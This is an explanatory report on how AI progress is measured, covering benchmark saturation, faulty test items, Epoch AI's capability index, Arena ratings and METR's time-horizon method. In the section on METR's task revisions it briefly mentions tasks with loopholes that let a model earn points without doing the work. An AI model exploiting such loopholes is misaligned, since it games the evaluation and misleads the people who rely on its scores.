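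Martínez also checked the score by running GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions 50 times. It got 75.6% right on average, almost exactly the original researchers' 75.7%. Changing the prompt affected the score more than rerunning the questions did. GPT-4 got 70.9% with only a plain request to answer the question and 79.5% with several worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

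The essay score is less certain. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays the model had written. They compared its answers with a set of good Maryland answers whose marks were unknown. An official grader might have given GPT-4 more or less than its 140 out of 200.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is a current example. According to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that collects benchmark results, it has 198 science questions written by people with PhDs, and experts take half an hour or more on each. In the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions.

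GPT-6 Astra is better at science than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scores only 1.4 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test of scientific work on a computer, Astra scores 64.6% and Sol scores 22.4%. Someone who followed only GPQA Diamond would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

Researchers respond by writing harder tests, and each successor to MMLU has been more difficult than the last.

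| Test | Introduced | Early score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 70.0% (GPT-3.5) | At least 93% |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | About 39% (GPT-4) | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 9.1% | 55%, or 65% with tools |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 100% |

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of specialist questions from academics and rejected those that leading models could already answer. This selection partly explains the very low early score of 9.1%, which Codesota reports second-hand, and means that the score was never a fair estimate of how much models knew about specialist subjects. The best score also depends on the set-up. Epoch AI lists 55%, while OpenAI's table, in which models could use tools, lists 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Of the four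 tests, this is the only one on which scores can still rise much.

FrontierMath was supposed to stay difficult for models much longer than it did. Mathematicians wrote its problems for Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. When the first set appeared in November 2024, no model could solve 2% of it. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a small group of research-level problems, the hardest of which take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of these in late 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro then raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Less than a year after GPT-5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

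OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models have an unfair advantage on them. GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on those 28 problems, solving 5, than on the 20 OpenAI could not see, of which it solved 10.

Each of these tests is informative for only a few years, and often for much less. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would both score close to zero on FrontierMath, so it can't show that GPT-4 was better. MMLU clearly shows GPT-4's improvement but can't separate the models of 2026. No test in the table gives useful scores for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so measuring the pace over the whole period requires linking results from several tests.

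### Faulty questions

Scores can also level off because the remaining questions are wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source programs. A model has to fix each bug, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI selected the bugs from a larger collection in 2024 and had three experienced programmers review each problem. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a slowdown.

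OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In most of the faulty ones, the hidden tests rejected correct fixes. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Some tests checked for fixes to different bugs that the description left out.

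About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are faulty. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. The limit may be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The best recorded score on the benchmark in late November 2026 was 83%.

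Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In at least one case, its written reasoning drew on the program's later release notes. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recall some of the original repairs from training. It concluded that higher scores no longer meant better programming, so it stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

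OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after only a few months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could legitimately score much above 70%. Higher scores are possible because some tests are so weak that an incomplete repair passes, which the human reviewers thought was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The 57-point rise surely includes real improvement, but nobody can say how much.

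Even FrontierMath, which experts wrote and reviewed, had many errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. The changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4.

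The two Tier 4 records are therefore not quite on the same scale. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the old version, in which a correct answer could count as wrong. If the model had done as well on the faulty problems as on the sound ones, it would have scored about 50%. The rise to 97.6% would then still be about 48 percentage points, instead of 67.

One way to avoid wrong answer keys is to use questions that nobody has answered. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems, all still open in August 2026, from a well-known list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. At first there were no solutions to memorise, but people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68, according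 to Epoch AI, and later models may be trained on those solutions.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4, and from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Saturation also makes it hard to compare one generation's progress with the next's. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It could not use the same tests for both, because by 2025 models were close to full marks on most benchmarks where GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score. OpenAI's o3 had scored 93% on MMLU, and its smaller o4-mini 99% on HumanEval.

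Epoch AI instead chose tests that were widely cited in each period, especially those on which the older model did badly. For GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond, hard problems from the MATH benchmark, and the mock AIME. It found large gains in both generations.

That result shows that GPT-5 could do many things GPT-4 could not, but it can't show that the two steps were equally large. Large gains were likely in both periods from the start, because tests that an older model fails leave plenty of room for a newer one to improve, and researchers stop citing tests on which nobody makes progress. Epoch AI itself called the method naive and the choice of tests subjective. It also measured gains in percentage points, which it called an imperfect measure near the top of the scale.

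Another limitation is that Epoch AI had no results on some tests for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used later versions, from June 2023 and, for the mock AIME, April 2024. Those versions were probably better than the original, so the full gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was probably larger than reported.

The time horizon was the only measure that Epoch AI could apply to both the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first step took 33 months and the second took 29, so the time horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods.

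Many users were still disappointed with GPT-5, partly because of how it was launched. OpenAI removed older models that people liked, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers after complaints, and Sam Altman said that a fault in the system for choosing between models had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day. Users were also making a different comparison from Epoch AI's. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and each made the next model less surprising, whereas it had released nothing between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that most users would have noticed as a new generation. Anyone already using o3 had seen most of the improvement since 2023 before GPT-5 arrived. If the time horizon doubles every six months, it would grow by only about half in the four months from o3 to GPT-5.

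## Scoring models of different years on one scale

GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra have no useful test in common, but each shares tests with models released in between. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both have scores on MMLU, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath. Researchers can use these overlaps to put every model on one scale.

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which Epoch AI has since refined. The researchers worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the research. They started from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty.

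### Ability, difficulty and slope

In this method each model has one number, its ability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is the logistic function of a(C − D):

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% as ability increases and falling towards zero as ability decreases.

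For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-4's index value of 122 is 18 below the difficulty. Multiplying −18 by the slope gives −1.8, which the formula converts to a predicted score of 14%. The formula predicts 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (index value 130), 73% for GPT-5 (150) and 96% for the best model of early December 2026 (173).

Equal steps in ability give unequal steps in score on this test:

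| Ability | a(C − D) | Predicted score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −3 | 5% | |
| 120 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 130 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 140 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 150 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 160 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 170 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

The log-odds of a correct answer, shown in the second column, rise by exactly 1 at each step, though the scores alone make progress seem to speed up until the middle of the table and then slow down. The index therefore measures gains in log-odds, converted at a different rate for each test.

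A benchmark's slope is the rise in a model's log-odds score for each index point it gains. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes a rise of about 2.8 in log-odds, which is about 13 index points on ARC-AGI (2.8 ÷ 0.21) and about 35 on WeirdML (2.8 ÷ 0.08). A steep benchmark separates models close to its difficulty well, but it saturates after little progress.

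### How overlapping tests link the years

A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes, which nobody can observe directly, by adjusting them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

For example, suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. On the older test, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%, so their log-odds are −1 and +1. Dividing the difference of 2 by the slope puts B 20 points above A. On the newer test, B scores 12% and model C scores 88%, so their log-odds are −2 and +2, and C is 40 points above B. C is therefore 60 points above A, although they never took the same test. The newer test is also 30 points harder than the older one, because B is 10 points above the older test's difficulty and 20 points below the newer test's.

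In practice, the slopes are also unknown, and estimating them requires several models that were scored on both tests. If two models' scores differ by 1 in log-odds on one test and by 2 on the other, the second test's slope is twice as large.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores, since such a model would link the tests too weakly. They estimated the models' abilities without using release dates or training compute, so the steady rise they found in the best models' abilities does not come from an assumption that later or larger models are better.

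The method is weakest for the newest and hardest tests. Nearly all models score close to zero on them, where the curve is so flat that large differences in ability barely affect the score. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for these tests are probably too high, and the margins of error are certainly wide.

By late 2026 the index drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI first corrects the scores for guessing and for known faults in the tests. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25% on average, GPT-3.5's 70% becomes 60% and GPT-4's 86.4% becomes 82%. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the old FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so it treats 60% as full marks. If a model can run at several levels of effort, Epoch AI uses the model's best result on each benchmark.

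A model now needs at least four corrected scores between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range contain little information about ability. The current method also accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others. It produces a range of plausible abilities for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

The fit still does not determine the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving the WinoGrande test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage gains on the index are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the first scale and 23%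 above it on the second.

### From GPT-3.5 to the leader of late 2026

The original GPT-3.5 came out too early to have an index value. The nearest substitute is a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo released in June 2023, three months after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)* gives it a score of 106. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists scores of 122 for GPT-4 and 173 for the best model.

| Model | Index value | Date of value | Range |
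|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | 106 | Late November 2026 | Not shown |
| GPT-4 | 122 | Early December 2026 | Not shown |
| GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed | None now; 147.3 to 156.3 in mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | Mid-2026 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
| Best model | 173 | Early December 2026 | Not shown |

GPT-5 no longer has a range, because it is one of the two fixed points. The range for any other model now describes its position relative to those two.

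Epoch AI's pages for individual models each give a single score, but the ranges in its mid-2026 table suggest how uncertain those scores are. The range is 6 points wide for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 11 for Claude Fable 5 and 19 for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max's range is wider than the gap between the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

Published values also change. In late October 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024)* listed the June 2023 version at 113, and about a month later that version was at 106. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly as new results enter the joint fit, even for models whose own scores have not changed, but this 7-point drop equals almost half of the present 16-point gap to GPT-4. Anyone who calculates a pace from the index should therefore take both values from the same day.

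The same October page shows how much a model's score can depend on the links between tests. It puts the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 3 points above the June 2023 version. Yet the older version scored higher on MMLU, 69% against 67%, and that is the only test in Epoch AI's comparison on which both were scored. The newer version's other scores in the comparison come from harder tests, such as 12% on the most difficult MATH problems, and its lead depends on how other models did on those tests.

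### Human votes and averaged scores

Arena ratings avoid fixed questions altogether. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win this share of their contests:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) ÷ 400))

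A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. The win rate follows the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with a rival model in place of the benchmark. In OpenAI's blind comparison, GPT-4 won 70.2% of the time against GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a lead of about 149 points.

Votes have the advantage of no maximum score, since a better model can always win more often. But they measure what visitors like, on whatever requests they type. A well-presented wrong answer can beat a correct one if the visitor doesn't know the subject.

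Companies can also influence which results the public sees. Singh and colleagues showed in 2025 that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted the Arena rankings (recounted in Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Choosing the best of several results inflates a rating even if nobody tampers with the votes. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points too high. That adds only two percentage points to the expected share of wins against an equal rival, but is enough to change the order when the leading models have similar ratings.

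The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler than either of these scales. It averages a model's results on a set of tests covering areas such as office work, programming and science. The firm runs the tests itself, so developers can't improve their scores by leaving out bad results. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra at 53, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

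However, averages are only comparable between models scored on the same tests, and Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them. Each revision starts a new scale. The firm's page for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now lists a score of 57 instead of 53 at the same maximum effort, most likely because of a revision. This 4-point difference is two-thirds of Astra's original 6-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, and comparing Astra's new score with Sol's old one would show a gain of 10. The effort setting affects the score even more, since Astra scores only 43 at its lowest setting.

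This index is easy to understand and consistent when comparing the best models in a single month. It is of little use for measuring improvement since GPT-3.5 unless someone runs GPT-3.5 on the current tests, and GPT-3.5 would fail most of them completely.

### Whether one number is enough

The ECI formula implies that a model with higher ability than another should do better on every benchmark. Real models don't always follow this pattern, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model can do.

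To see how far the assumption fails, they compared the predicted scores with the real ones. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and the Gemini models did better.

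Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies specialise. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of almost the same data, in which it took two components to explain most of the variation. One resembled general ability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", distinguished models that are strong at programming but weak at mathematics and images.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, gave each model several hidden abilities, such as mathematics, logical reasoning and following instructions. These abilities depend on the model's size, the amount of training data and a term shared by its whole family, such as Meta's Llama 3. Each benchmark can draw on several abilities in different proportions. The researchers fitted this framework to hundreds of models on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard,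 a public ranking of models that anyone can download. A separate pattern for each skill described the results better than one overall law.

That finding concerns how scores grow with size and data, so it does not directly test the ECI, which uses neither. But it implies that two models can reach the same overall score in different ways, and may improve at different rates when their developers make them larger.

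A more basic objection concerns what the single number represents. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns examined construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Researchers had borrowed a method from the study of human intelligence that uses a few hidden factors to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Applied to language models, the method produced one dominant factor, which Kearns concluded was largely a stand-in for model size.

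Something similar would happen if a school tested children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running. The older children would do better at all three, and a statistician who didn't know their ages might conclude that the tests measured one underlying talent. Kearns built a statistical model that treats a language model's size as a separate influence on several abilities. It fitted the data better than the intelligence-style method. It also predicted results on kinds of benchmark left out of the fit more accurately than the existing method based on size and performance.

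This matters less when the ECI is used to compare generations. If GPT-5 is better than GPT-3.5 at nearly everything because OpenAI used more computing power, better data and more post-training, one number can still summarise the improvement without explaining it. Two leading models from the same month differ much less in size and age, and the differences between their skills matter more. Someone choosing a model for programming would learn more from programming tests than from the ECI.

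Epoch AI partly answers the objection with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematical tests as a typical model at 160, but worse on other tests.

Scoring every model on a full set of skills would need far more data. Epoch AI's page for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo shows only five scores, for reasoning puzzles, common sense, reading, school mathematics and general knowledge. None of these can show how well the model would have carried out a long programming task, so a multi-skill index would have to assume that score. The single index makes an assumption too, that untested skills match the tested ones, but it requires far fewer estimates.

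### Whether the intervals mean anything

According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That is a much stronger claim than a ranking, which gives the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them. A list of runners in finishing order, for example, doesn't show whether second place was a second or an hour behind first.

There is a serious case that the index is closer to the list of runners, and that nobody has a scale of general capability on which equal distances mean equal improvements. Part of the case is mathematical. Replace every index value with a new number that doubles for each 10 index points, with GPT-4 set at 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo becomes 0.33, GPT-5 becomes 7 and the leader of December 2026 becomes 34. Convert the difficulties in the same way, and this formula gives exactly the same predictions as before:

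predicted score = K^b ÷ (K^b + E^b)

Here K is the new ability, E is the new difficulty and b is 14.4 times the old slope. GPT-4 still scores 14% on the invented benchmark and GPT-5 still scores 73%, but the distances between models are very different.

| Step | Distance on the index | Distance on the doubling scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 | 16 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 28 | 6 |
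| GPT-5 to the leader of December 2026 | 23 | 27 |

Compared with the step before it, the last step is a little smaller on the index but more than four times as large on the doubling scale. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, because both predict the same results.

Epoch AI has some reason for its choice of formula, which is standard in educational testing and turns equal steps in ability into equal steps in log-odds on any one test. In chess, this gives rating differences a practical meaning, because a 100-point lead implies the same odds of winning against any opponent. Differences on the ECI have no such fixed meaning, because its slopes vary by benchmark. A gain of 10 index points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

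The method also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which the fit can only shift or stretch. A test with only very easy and very hard questions would break this assumption, because scores would rise quickly, stall and then rise again. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

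The kind of test has also changed. Many of the older benchmarks in the index, such as HellaSwag and TriviaQA, test common sense or factual knowledge. The newer ones include programming, operating a computer and research mathematics. Developers rarely run new models on the old tests, and the best score Epoch AI lists for HellaSwag is 95%, no higher than GPT-4's. The 51-point gap between GPT-4 and the current leader therefore spans a change in the kind of task being tested.

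These changes depend partly on the models. Researchers write tests that current models partly fail, and companies train their models for the kinds of work that people test. If new benchmarks concentrate on the skills that are improving fastest, the index will rise faster than it would with a constant mix of skills. This could have affected the result in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, in which the top score rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

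The weighting is also partly accidental. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. The current list contains several related pairs, including two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, which tests how well models use a computer.

Even a perfect scale of benchmark success would not measure usefulness, because a model may save an accountant no time until it is reliable enough that nobody has to check its work.

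None of this affects the order of the models. GPT-5 stays ahead of GPT-4, and GPT-4 ahead of GPT-3.5, under any order-preserving rescaling, and the gaps between them are large enough that their order is not in doubt. The index can also predict how a model will do on a test it has not taken, as long as that test resembles the ones used to fit the index.

Ho and colleagues also tried the harder task of predicting models' time horizons from their ability. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with known time horizons, and checked it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation. When they used scores from each of the 18 benchmarks with enough data instead, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, so the close fit could easily be luck. Epoch AI has since included time horizons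 among the index's 59 benchmarks, so the same check would now be partly circular.

Such links give index points a practical meaning that the formula alone does not. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 28-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 equals 5.6 doublings, or an almost 50-fold increase. Epoch AI's direct comparison found a 25-fold increase, so the rule gives the right order of magnitude but is a poor substitute for measuring the time horizon.

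## Measuring tasks by the time they take people

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is expressed in hours and minutes, which are more familiar than index points. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI system can work on its own. METR tests agents, which are models equipped with tools and left to work through many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A set of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work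 on them in parallel.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps of up to 30 seconds, 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

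| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster |

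The researchers timed professionals who had about five years' experience on average. The professionals made more than 800 attempts and worked 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. The researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. A program scored the results, and on tasks with partial credit a model had to reach a threshold based on human performance. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

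probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but here a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes people instead of being estimated from the models' own results.

On the original tasks, β averages about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. If a model with this slope has a four-hour horizon, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter. Multiplying 2 by 0.6 gives 1.2, which the formula converts to a 77% chance of success.

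| Human time of task | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | none | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |

These percentages are averages over many tasks, and a model's chances on any one task can be very different. For example, METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

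### From half a minute to a working week

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about half a minute for GPT-3.5 and about five minutes for GPT-4. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and measured 14 models again. The estimate for GPT-4 fell to 3.5 minutes. METR left out GPT-3.5 because testing it would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so the 2025 estimate is still the only one for that model.

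| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | About 16 hours |

The newest figure, from a third and longer set of tasks, is a horizon of about one human working week for GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information.

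The revised values for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are from January. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. GPT-5's horizon could therefore now be anywhere from just under three hours to about three and a half. The margins of error are much wider, at 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and two to eight hours for GPT-5 in METR's January estimates.

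The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is tenfold on the original figures, or 3.3 doublings. With GPT-4's revised value, it is sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. The implied doubling time again depends on whether the interval starts with the first GPT-3.5 models or with ChatGPT.

| Interval | Tenfold gain | Sevenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 364 days | 110 days | 130 days |
| 104 days | 31 days | 37 days |

A doubling every 31 days would have taken the horizon from five minutes to about 270 hours within a year, but GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, reached nine minutes on the original tasks. METR's chart uses the longer interval. OpenAI had withdrawn the first GPT-3.5 models by the time of the paper, so Kwa and colleagues tested a substitute that OpenAI described as equally good and plotted it at the original release date.

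The gains that Epoch AI reported, 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, also rest on the original tasks. On the revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, or about 50 times if the March correction took the full 20% off GPT-5 and nothing off GPT-4. GPT-3 has no revised value, but the 36-fold ratio implies that its original horizon was nine seconds. GPT-4's revised horizon is only 23 times that. The horizon would then have doubled about every seven months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The models are the same, so the differences from Epoch AI's figures come from METR's changes to its tasks and methods.

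### Doubling times and yearly factors

Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A doubling time of d months means the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ d) each year, which is about 3.3 for seven months.

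| Trend | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 months | 3.3 |
| From 2023, original tasks | 5.4 months | 4.6 |
| From 2023, revised tasks | 4.3 months | 6.9 |
| From 2024, revised tasks | 2.9 months | 17 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over three years, growth by a factor of 3.3 a year makes the horizon 36 times as long, and growth by a factor of 6.9 a year makes it about 330 times as long.

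For the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. It changed the instructions or scoring of some tasks and the human completion time of others. Most of the tasks it removed or reworded had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model earn points without doing the work. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

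These changes lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. A line through the new estimates is steeper, but the models are the same, so this does not by itself show that progress has sped up. METR thinks the added tasks follow a slightly different trend because their mix of difficulty is slightly different.

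METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the revised tasks. The 20% is the reduction in doubling time, from 165 days to 131, which increases the number of doublings per year by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

METR also moved to different testing software, which had less effect overall but mattered for some models. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days on both sets of tasks, partly because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations.

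### The people behind the minutes

The method depends entirely on the human times, which critics have challenged on several grounds. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. METR replies that its testers are skilled professionals, most of them from the world's top 100 universities. This supports their competence but does little to show that they are typical.

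METR also discards failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, and nearly half of the attempts on tasks longer than a minute failed. If slower workers are the ones who give up, the recorded time is too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for this and for the uncertainty in each timing. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. If every timing were off by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

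An error that multiplies all the human times by the same number changes every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. The trend is therefore much better established than any single horizon, as Kwa and colleagues had argued from the start. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. METR may have introduced one by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

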